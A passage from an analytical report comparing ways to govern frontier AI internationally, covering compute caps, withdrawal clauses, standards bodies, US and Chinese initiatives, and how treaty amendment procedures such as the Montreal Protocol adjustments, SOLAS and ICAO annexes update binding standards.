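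Finke would reverse the order of the ozone treaties by imposing limits first and settling the conditions for lifting them later, on the grounds that AI advances far faster than the ozone layer thinned. The weakness is that a government that wants to train larger models can refuse every proposed condition and wait for the five-year limits to expire. Even then, the limits would have been in force for five years, whereas a state that blocks a protocol under a framework convention prevents limits from the start.

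The two proposals differ on withdrawal. Finke suggests four months' notice, because a country outside the agreement could build a frontier data centre in about that time and members would need to respond. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would include no withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, and the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. It would also remain exposed to sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence.

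A treaty that states can leave easily is easier to join but less useful in a crisis. Stricter exit rules, however, may not stop a determined state. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and later tested a nuclear bomb, although many parties still do not recognise its withdrawal.

### The argument that stepwise standards arrive too late

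Supporters of framework conventions expect early rules to be weak and later ones to be stronger. This approach works when states can learn from a failure and correct it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives reasons to think that states could not do so with the most dangerous AI models. Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty with the 10²⁴ limit.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors, which are hard to hide, but running it afterwards takes only a few. Developers also make many copies of a model during training, and the largest open-weight models fit into about a terabyte of storage. A government could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to a rival that no copy survived. Controlling the model would then mean watching every small cluster able to run it, which is far harder than preventing one large training run. There may also be no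 clear warning that a model will be dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict its abilities before training.

Under these assumptions, a protocol that takes effect even a year after the first such model would come too late for control to be practical. A framework convention on the timetable of the climate or biodiversity treaties would not produce such a protocol for a decade or more.

The argument is strong for models that are dangerous as soon as they exist, or that could largely automate AI research and produce more dangerous successors. It is much weaker for harms that build up over time, such as job losses, unsafe products or unequal access, because states can tighten a rule after seeing its effects. It therefore supports an early limit on training, but gives no reason to abandon a framework convention for trade or labour.

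Barnett's own recommendations are milder than a ban and include tracking AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and sharing information between the United States and China. These steps would keep a later limit possible while imposing a fairly small burden today. A framework convention could require several of them in its main text.

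### Why a narrow treaty may not be faster

A fixed limit also goes out of date. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a model trained within a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could in three years be as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, and at the highest rate it could pass that level within one year.

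Narrow treaties therefore need regular updates too. The review by Scholefield and colleagues describes one proposal for states to meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, and a suggestion from other researchers to revise it every couple of months. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body can change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. This would be quicker than a vote among nearly 200 governments because fewer states must agree, and a protocol with few members could have the same advantage.

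Nuclear test treaties show that a narrow subject does not guarantee quick entry into force. The Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect in October 1963, two months after its signature and a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which set a single limit of 150 kilotons, took sixteen years to enter into force because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about verification. Both governments said in the meantime that they would respect the limit, so a limit can have some effect before it becomes binding. In both cases, the speed depended more on what the two governments wanted than on how much the treaty covered.

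States can also combine the two forms. They adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980 with three protocols, and a country had to accept at least two of them to join. In 1995 they added a protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. An AI convention could likewise open for signature with a protocol on frontier training attached. The protocol would still need ratification, and negotiators would have to agree on its limit by the day of signature. Agreeing on the limit is also the hardest part of a separate treaty. Combining the two forms could also let a dispute over another issue, such as technology transfer, delay the limit.

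A broader agreement might nevertheless attract more members, because countries without frontier developers gain little from a cap besides safety. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and the sharing of AI's benefits the most promising incentives for joining, but including them would make a narrow treaty more like a framework convention.

### Timing and political will

Neither kind of treaty would be ready if the danger were only months away. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned on 12 September 2026 that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). That would be March 2027, before even the Council of Europe's finished convention could take effect. If the danger is twenty years away, a framework convention could produce a protocol in time even at the slow pace of the past.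 The choice between the two kinds of treaty matters most if a dangerous model is likely within roughly two to ten years and would be hard to contain once trained.

A separate treaty matters only if the United States and China are willing to accept limits, and so far they have agreed on much less. Their September 2026 summit produced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for serious incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It was unclear which incidents would qualify. Even the strictest proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would be reached gradually, in six stages, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Secure channels of this kind belong to the second stage and talks on a training ban to the third, so governments are still near the start.

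Some of the demand for limits now comes from the AI industry. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest AI companies endorsed slower development in September. But Huamani and Chan (2026) found in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump are obstacles to a slowdown.

Both governments also have their own reasons to refuse. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Wagman (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes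 could work without trust. The two countries would still have to agree on what the signs are.

Until Washington and Beijing agree to cap training, a framework convention has the advantage that other states can start on it, with duties to report incidents and test models. If the two did agree, they would have little reason to wait for a universal convention, and a short treaty between them would probably be the quickest way to set the cap. The 1963 nuclear test ban suggests that a frightening event could bring about such an agreement. Supporters of fixed limits take little comfort from this, because they think the event could itself be the release of a model that nobody can withdraw.

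## The case for existing bodies, smaller groups and national rules

Governments would have to negotiate a framework convention or a narrow treaty on frontier AI from scratch, and many researchers and officials doubt that this is worth the effort. Some would rely on the organisations that already write AI standards. Others prefer agreements among a few willing governments on one subject at a time. The US government rejects central global rules altogether. Supporters of a convention reply that overlapping bodies leave gaps and bind nobody, which is true of only some of these arrangements.

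### A network of existing bodies

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2025) calls attempts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited" to the problem. Even developers cannot fully predict what their models will do, and no single body has the expertise to address risks that range from biased hiring tools to biological weapons. If many bodies work in parallel, the others can continue when one fails, and governments can compare results and copy what works. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues also argue that a central body would risk delay from bureaucracy and from the rivalry between the United States and China.

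Their best evidence is that ideas have spread from the G7, the group of seven large, wealthy democracies, without any country having to ratify anything. In 2016 Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7's digital ministers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, took up the work and in 2019 adopted principles on AI that reached 44 countries. In 2023 the G7 wrote a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced models, known as the Hiroshima code after that year's summit. Another 49 governments joined a group that supports it, and the OECD built a system for companies to report how they apply it.

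Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment come to a similar view in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They expect AI to end up governed by a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in overall charge. Such a system can change piece by piece as new problems appear. It also lets governments take each question to the body most likely to give the answer they want.

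Kerry and colleagues model their network on the internet, which has no central governing body. Separate organisations with little government involvement maintain the technical rules that let computers exchange data. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those rules largely enforce themselves. A device that ignores them cannot connect, whereas an AI model works just as well if its developer skips a safety test, and may reach the market sooner. The Brookings paper acknowledges a related problem, that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet later.

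### How ISO, IEC and ITU make AI standards

Much of the network's detailed work takes place in three organisations. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are associations of national standards bodies, with one member per country. They run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. In February 2025, Kerry and colleagues reported that SC 42 had members from 59 countries and had published 21 AI standards, with eight more under way, which was more than any other body.

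The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), covers how an organisation manages its AI. It requires a policy, clear responsibilities, risk assessments and regular internal reviews, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation has them. The standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, so a company could hold the certificate and still release a dangerous model.

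ISO and the IEC share a rulebook, under which a standard normally passes through five steps:

1. **Proposal.** A national member or another authorised body suggests a standard. The committee votes on whether to start, and several members must promise experts.
2. **Drafting.** A working group writes the text, and the committee comments until it reaches consensus, which means no sustained opposition on important points, not unanimity.
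3. **Enquiry.** National members have twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's active members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. **Final vote.** Members have eight more weeks to approve the finished text. The committee can skip this vote if the draft needed no technical changes.
5. **Review.** Within five years of publication, members decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw the standard.

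ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. A committee can choose an 18- or 24-month schedule, or publish a less formal specification sooner, with less agreement required.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency with 194 member states, and companies and universities can join its standards work for a fee. Once a study group considers a technical draft ready, members have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises a substantive objection, the ITU approves the draft. This approval stage takes about two months on average, but writing the draft takes much longer. For texts with consequences for regulation, the ITU uses a slower procedure in which member states make the final decision.

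None of the three organisations pays the experts who write its standards. Their employers cover salaries and travel, and some national bodies also charge for a seat on the committee that prepares the country's position. A company normally pays at least 31,800 Swiss francs a year for full membership of the ITU's standards sector, though some small firms, universities and members from poorer countries pay less. ISO and the IEC also sell most of their standards, so a small firm may have to buy the text before it can follow it. These costs favour large companies, and Kerry and colleagues accept that poorer countries need better access for these standards to be legitimate.

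The network can therefore agree on a code of conduct quickly, but detailed standards take longer, even when a law depends on them. The G7 launched its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published the code of conduct that October. Also in May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, to deliver standards supporting the EU's AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. A convention that relied on the same committees for its technical detail would be just as slow.

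Industry standards are voluntary, but they can gain legal weight without a new treaty. Governments can write them into law or into their contracts with suppliers, and world trade rules push countries to base their technical regulations on them. Under the AI Act, once the Commission has published a reference to a European standard, regulators presume that a company that follows it meets the matching legal requirement.

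This works only where a legislature has passed a law for the standard to support. Most of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have no binding rules on general-purpose models, so a technical standard for testing those models would have no law to support there. A convention could oblige its parties to pass such a law, but for countries that stay out, the treaty would be as voluntary as any ISO standard.

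### Small groups, one subject at a time

Even when governments disagree about AI as a whole, a few may agree on one part of it. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest co-operation among allies, and only narrow agreement in bodies that include every country. They also think the right group depends on the subject. Rules on military AI have to start with the United States and China, because no wider consensus is possible without them. Other governments can join in stages once those two have agreed.

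*Moving beyond competition*, by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, makes a version of this case that starts from subjects instead of countries. The paper, published by the Bennett School of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge, recommends co-operation in five fields: agriculture, education, healthcare, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity. It argues that the benefits in these fields are plain and the security worries manageable, so governments can make progress without first settling broad principles. Success there could build enough confidence for harder subjects.

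They base the argument on 714 policy documents published between 2016 and March 2024.

| Organisation | Documents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | 363 | 51% |
| NATO | 145 | 20% |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | 143 | 20% |
| United Nations | 63 | 9% |

Turobov and colleagues used ChatGPT to help identify themes in the texts, checked the themes by hand, and mapped the connections between them. They found that the organisations' approaches complement one another more than they conflict. All four shifted in a similar way, from optimism about the technology in 2016–2018 to ethical principles in 2019–2021, and then to more detailed frameworks that weigh innovation against risk.

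The study is good evidence that the four organisations describe AI in compatible terms, but much weaker evidence that rival governments would co-operate. China belongs to neither the OECD nor NATO, which together produced 71 percent of the documents. The period studied also ends before the EU adopted the AI Act and before the change of US administration in January 2025. A defence alliance and a trade body have little reason to contradict each other, since they deal with different subjects. Their texts can be compatible and still leave a subject that neither covers.

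Official language is also a poor guide to what states will do. One UN text in the sample calls weapons that select and kill people without human involvement "morally repugnant" and says international law should prohibit them, but no treaty does so yet.

The paper's five fields are those where governments would find it easiest to work together, with the partial exception of cybersecurity, where the knowledge that protects one country's networks can help it attack another's. The five fields don't include chips, labour or open-weight models, and trade appears mainly as the WTO's perspective. Governments could therefore follow the paper's advice in full and still have no common rules in any of those areas. Starting where agreement is possible might be a reason to choose these fields, but a shared system for crop data gives states little practice at limiting something that each of them wants.

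Small groups also exclude many countries, and UNCTAD counted 118 that were absent from seven major AI initiatives. This objection is serious for rules on trade or access to computing power, which affect every country. It is less serious for the testing of frontier models, because very few countries host the companies that build them, and a country outside the group is still safer if those companies test their models properly. Small groups can also grow. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on the day it opened in 1987, and every UN member state has since joined.

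The Paris Declaration of November 2026 is the current test of this approach on frontier AI. Its nine governments agreed on a common evaluation framework much faster than 190 governments could have, but the United States and China, two of the governments that matter most, did not sign.

### The US government and voluntary national rules

The United States has objected to central rules on AI throughout President Trump's second term. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, says that too many international bodies, including the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the ITU, have promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct. It also accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States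 rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He said responsibility lay with independent, sovereign nations, and he rejected global governance again at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

This position rests on the claims that central rules would slow innovation and that an international body could give rivals influence over American technology. The first claim is debatable, but the second is harder for supporters of a convention to answer, because a treaty body with one vote per country would give the United States far less weight than its companies have in the market.

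The administration still takes part in international work on AI. The action plan tells American diplomats and officials to argue for US positions inside standards bodies. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the job of helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards. That September, Trump told the General Assembly that his government would develop an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975. Washington therefore objects mainly to new authority over AI, and much less to technical standards it can shape or treaties it already belongs to.

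Negotiators of a framework convention on AI could not count on the United States remaining a member, even if it joined. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country to leave 66 international organisations and agreements, including the best-known framework convention, the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. An AI convention would begin with less support in Washington than the climate convention once had.

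The administration's own alternative is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only systems far beyond human ability. According to Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

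If the companies keep to those dates, auditors will be in place about three months after the signing. No treaty could take effect that quickly. The accord covers most of the American companies that build frontier models, as well as the main designer of the chips they use. It did not need a vote in Congress. But without one, a company can abandon its promises without breaking a law written to enforce them, and a later president can drop the arrangement. Other governments have no part in choosing the auditors or setting the minimum standards, although their citizens use the same models.

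The usual objection that voluntary rules bind nobody is correct, but a convention without the United States would not bind these six companies at home either. It could reach them only through the countries where they sell, as the EU already does with the AI Act. The voluntary schemes also overlap somewhat, since Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration as well. If outside auditors in the United States and evaluators in the Paris group come to rely on the same tests, a common standard could emerge without the US government accepting an international one. Neither text requires the two groups to use the same tests, and the companies would have a large say in which tests were chosen.

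Governments that want binding rules can also pass their own. Kerry and colleagues point to China, which adopted some of the earliest AI laws, covering recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and public chatbots. China's rules also require generated content to follow Communist Party doctrine, which shows how far national rules can diverge. A country can tailor such laws to its own courts and values and change them without other governments' agreement. However, some companies must then meet several sets of requirements, and countries can still be exposed to a model that another government has chosen not to regulate.

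### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States resists new institutions, but China proposed one, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Brazil, Russia, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela among them; Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan also signed. Eight more countries, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, followed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, not including the United States.

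The agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. As summarised in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), it commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The text also covers the organisation's functions, structure, decision-making and membership, write Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. They describe three areas of planned work:

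- **Building capacity:** training, joint research and better access to AI technology and services, especially for developing countries.
- **Matching supply with demand:** industrial co-operation between members, and shared open-source projects.
- **Global governance:** support for the UN's role and for the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital policy that UN member states adopted in 2024.

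WAICO would leave its members largely free, which is the most relevant difference between it and a framework convention. Sun and Zhou call it a platform for exchange that will place no "unnecessary" restrictions on any country's AI development and will not affect members' co-operation with others. The agreement is a treaty that creates an institution, but the published accounts mention no duty on members to regulate AI and no procedure for adopting binding standards.

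The light obligations help explain the speed. China went from proposal to signature in under a year, and its legislature voted to ratify on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month (Kazakov, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). Governments can evidently create an AI institution quickly when one large country carries the political burden and nobody has to give anything up, but a convention with real duties would be harder for them to agree on.

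China presents WAICO as supporting the UN, and António Guterres has not treated it as a rival. He attended the signing and the next day called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that every nation needs a seat at the table, and WAICO, with 38 members, does not yet provide that.

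WAICO and a later UN convention could conflict over technical standards. Harmonising these standards is one of WAICO's main functions, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states. ISO, the IEC and the ITU already do this work. If WAICO's members promote standards they have agreed in those bodies, WAICO could contribute to both the bodies' work and the convention, much as the G7 contributed to the OECD's work. If they instead build their data centres and public services around separate standards, tied to the Chinese technology and training that come with membership, the convention would have to reconcile two established systems. Countries that had already invested in one would have money at stake.

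For now the first course is more likely, if only because WAICO is still being set up. Cao and Sun (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that China's foreign ministry said in November it would work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical co-operation with the Global South. WAICO's members could also negotiate as a bloc in any UN talks, and would probably prioritise access to AI over limits on it.

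China's argument for WAICO is close to the usual complaint against the network. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, describes AI governance as badly fragmented and developing countries as severely under-represented in it. WAICO gives some of those countries a founding role that the G7 never offered them. But it also adds to the fragmentation, since it is one more organisation, and the countries where most frontier models are built now belong to different ones.

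## How quickly treaty standards can be changed

A convention on AI could update its standards only as quickly as its amendment rules allow, and these rules vary widely between treaties. Under some treaties, a single meeting can change a binding figure for every party in about eight months, without a vote in any parliament. By contrast, one amendment to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste took twenty-four years to come into force. However, the quick procedures mostly cover the kinds of detail a treaty already contains, and drafting a change often takes longer than waiting for it to take legal effect.

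### Ordinary amendment

An ordinary amendment goes through most of the same steps as a new treaty. The parties adopt it, normally by consensus or a large majority, and it takes effect once enough of them, often two-thirds or three-quarters, have ratified it. It binds only the parties that ratify it, so a government that dislikes the change can avoid it by not ratifying, without having to object.

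This procedure sets no deadline. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, shortened the wait by requiring only twenty ratifications for each amendment. Even so, the amendment they adopted in London in June 1990 did not take effect until August 1992, and the one they adopted in Kigali in October 2016 did not take effect until January 2019. The Basel amendment, which bars richer countries from exporting hazardous waste to poorer ones, needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties, and governments argued for years about how to count them. The parties adopted it in September 1995, and it took effect in December 2019.

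Ordinary amendment also leaves some parties following the new text and others the old one. An AI company that sells in forty countries could face two or three versions of the same testing rule.

### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

For chemicals it already lists, the ozone treaty has a much faster route, called adjustment. Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out the steps:

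1. **Notice.** The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
2. **Vote.** The parties try for consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided the majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others.
3. **Notification.** The UN, which keeps the treaty's official records, sends the decision to every party.
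4. **Legal force.** Six months after that notice, the new limit binds all parties, unless the decision sets another date.

There is no opt-out. A government that loses the vote must comply or leave the protocol.

Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol have taken about eight months to come into force after adoption, because the six-month waiting period starts only when the parties are notified. The parties adopted the first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) lists later adjustments that were adopted on 7 December 1995 and took legal force on 5 August 1996.

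Between 1990 and 2018 the parties adjusted the Montreal Protocol seven times, five of them in the first ten years. The original 1987 text would have halved the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. The early adjustments required richer countries to stop using them almost entirely from January 1996, and no parliament had to ratify the tighter limits.

An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol cannot add a new chemical; that requires a full amendment. The 1990 London meeting adopted adjustments and an amendment on the same day, and the adjustments took effect seventeen months before the amendment. AI negotiators would often face the same limit. They could tighten a test for an already listed danger within a year, but adding a danger that nobody had foreseen would require ratification.

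### Tacit acceptance under the ship-safety convention

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) covers ship safety, including lifeboats and fire doors, and is administered by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Governments adopted the present version in 1974 with a procedure called tacit acceptance, which treats a government as accepting an amendment unless it objects. Under the earlier version, amendments had waited years for enough governments to accept them.

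Article VIII, as reprinted with IMO's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2004), keeps ordinary amendment for the main articles and for the general chapter on inspections and certificates. Two-thirds of the parties must accept such a change, and it binds only those that do. For the technical chapters, the steps are:

1. **Notice.** IMO circulates the proposal at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
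2. **Vote.** Two-thirds of the parties voting in the committee adopt it, with at least a third of all parties present.
3. **Time to object.** Parties have two years to object, which the committee can shorten to one. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
4. **Legal force.** Six months later the amendment binds every party that has not objected. A party can also give itself up to a year's delay.

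The tonnage rule protects the countries with the most ships. An AI convention could adopt a similar rule based on computing power, which might persuade the United States to accept the procedure. But the United States hosts more AI computing power than any other country, so it could then come close to blocking a standard alone.

If a state objects to an amendment, other parties need not recognise its ship certificates on that matter, though they must recognise those of a state that has only delayed applying the amendment. Amendments on a ship's structure normally apply only to ships built after the amendments take effect. A similar rule for AI would exempt every model already released, including open-weight models that people could go on using for years.

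SOLAS could produce new binding rules every 18 months, but its members chose a slower schedule. In IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014), the committee restored an older practice under which amendments take effect together every four years, on 1 January 2020, 2024, 2028 and so on. An amendment adopted less than 18 months before one of these dates waits for the next, so the gap between adoption and legal force can reach five and a half years. Codes with their own timetables, such as the one on dangerous goods, are exempt.

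The committee has not kept strictly to the cycle. Amendments from three of its sessions all took effect on 1 January 2026, two years earlier than the cycle would have allowed, according to IMO's *SOLAS Consolidated Edition 2024, Supplement January 2026* (2026). The committee had adopted them between November 2022 and May 2024 (UK government, 2026), 19 to 38 months before they took effect. In its briefing *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 110)*, the ship certification company DNV expects another off-cycle change, with new rules for gas carriers to be adopted in December 2026 and take effect in July 2028.

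A regular cycle therefore does not have to mean frequent change. The IMO bundles changes and spaces them out so that shipyards and ministries can prepare for one date. Supporters of an AI convention instead want a cycle to force updates that might otherwise not happen.

### Annexes to the civil aviation convention

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) updates more technical material than any other body discussed here. It manages over 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures, most of them in the 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944.

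ICAO's 36-member Council adopts an amendment to an annex by a two-thirds vote, according to Poland's Civil Aviation Authority. Under Article 90 of the convention, all ICAO members then have at least three months to register disapproval, and only a majority of them can stop the change. No majority has ever done so, according to IMIBO's *ICAO Amendment Process*, an unofficial guide. The usual timetable it gives is eight months from adoption in March to application in November, including about four months for disapproval.

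A single state can refuse a standard more easily than under SOLAS. Article 38 lets any member that finds a standard impracticable, or prefers a different rule, depart from it by notifying ICAO, without anyone's permission. For an amendment, the member must give notice within sixty days of adoption. However, other countries have to recognise its airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if the rules they were issued under meet ICAO's minimum standards.

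ICAO's system is oddly rigid about when standards start to apply. Each standard carries a date from which it applies, and the United States' *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation* complains that only a further amendment can move that date once ICAO has published it. If the laboratories that had to run a new AI test were not ready in time, the parties would need a quicker way to postpone the date.

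### Technical changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex that lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. Listing a chemical subjects it to declarations and inspections. Article XV lets the parties change the list without ratification:

1. A party sends a proposal to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose head assesses its consequences within 60 days.
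2. The organisation's Executive Council, with 41 members, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change passes. If even one objects, the decision goes to the next Conference of the States Parties, which seeks consensus but can decide by two-thirds of those voting.
4. The change binds every party 180 days after notice of its approval, unless the Council or Conference sets another period.

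Governments first completed this procedure after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Novichok agents were not on the list, although chemists had known of them since the 1990s. In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of them, and the Council recommended the change on 14 January 2019. A government objected, so the Conference had to decide. It approved the change by consensus on 27 November 2019, along with a separate Russian proposal, and both took effect on 7 June 2020.

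That was just under twenty months after the proposal. Without the objection, the new listing could have taken effect around October 2019, so a single objection delayed it by about eight months but could not stop it. In an AI convention with nearly 200 members, at least one member would probably object to almost any important standard.

### What the quick procedures have in common

| Procedure | Vote to adopt | Legal wait | Who is bound | How a state refuses |
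|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | Consensus or a large majority | No fixed limit | Parties that ratify | It does not ratify |
| Montreal adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of both developing and other countries | Six months from notification | Every party | It cannot, short of leaving |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | Two-thirds of those voting | At least 18 months; up to five and a half years under the cycle | Every party that has not objected | It objects by the deadline, or takes a year's delay |
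| ICAO annex | Two-thirds of the Council | At least three months; usually about eight | Every member that has not notified a difference | It notifies a difference |
| Chemical weapons annex | Council recommendation without objection, or a Conference decision | 180 days from notification | Every party | It can force a Conference decision, but cannot opt out |

Under all four quick procedures, a parliament consents once, when the state joins the treaty, and later changes need no further ratification. Governments accept this because the treaties allow quick changes only to limits on chemicals already listed, the technical chapters of SOLAS, or annexes.

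With AI, negotiators would have to agree on what counts as technical. They could disagree about a training compute threshold, because it decides which companies have to submit to testing, and at any given time perhaps five or ten companies in two countries would be close to it. Those countries' governments might insist that changes to the threshold be ratified, even though it is the number that most needs frequent updates. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for this kind of dispute, in which its Conference also decides whether a contested change is technical.

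States can accept a quick procedure more easily if it lets them opt out. How often they do so is a matter of compliance, but opt-outs might be limited by rules like those on certificates in shipping and aviation. If a state refused an AI testing standard, other parties could refuse to recognise its test results.

### From first proposal to legal force

Drafting and consultation can take longer than the legal wait after adoption. At ICAO, a standard takes about two years to get from first proposal to adoption and applies about eight months later, so drafting and consultation take up three-quarters of the time. A Montreal Protocol adjustment takes at least fourteen months in practice, counting the six months' notice before the meeting and the roughly eight months after it, but not the scientific work behind the proposal. Changing SOLAS takes at least two years.

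ISO's voluntary standards usually take about three years, slightly longer than ICAO's binding ones. Standards are slow because experts have to agree on a text, whether or not the text will be legally binding. A treaty with a good procedure adds only a few months.

New subjects take far longer than revisions. The closest case to AI is in shipping. In May 2026, after nearly a decade of discussions, legal work and trials, IMO adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) lists the remaining steps as a phase to gather experience, work on a binding version in 2028, adoption by July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. By then, governments will have spent about fifteen years on the subject, even though tacit acceptance was available throughout.

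Some of that time was useful, because IMO's members could watch trial voyages before writing the rules. Shipowners can also use the voluntary code from July 2026 while IMO prepares the binding one. An AI convention could also start with a voluntary test and adopt a binding one after a year or two of use, but the first binding version would then come years after the convention.

### The pandemic agreement's missing annex

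A quick procedure for changing an annex is of no use until the annex exists. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the World Health Organization, but member states have yet to agree on its annex.

To get that far, negotiators put off the hardest question, which was what countries should get in return for sharing dangerous new pathogens. Laboratories need samples and genetic data from these pathogens to make vaccines, and the countries where outbreaks begin want a guaranteed share of those vaccines. The agreement leaves the terms to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts that annex, according to *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

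Governments gave themselves a year to finalize the PABS annex to the Pandemic Agreement and missed the deadline. WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026) reports that in May 2026 they extended the talks to May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026 if they finished early. They did not finish early, and after another round of talks in November they restated their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

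Governments disagree about the annex's substance, not its drafting. Linde Buder of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, compares the rival models proposed by African countries and the EU in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026). Both models include legally binding contracts and a network of laboratories co-ordinated by WHO. They differ on where samples and data should be held, the terms on which laboratories may share them, and when a user owes something in return. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms as a starting point for WHO's negotiations with each manufacturer.

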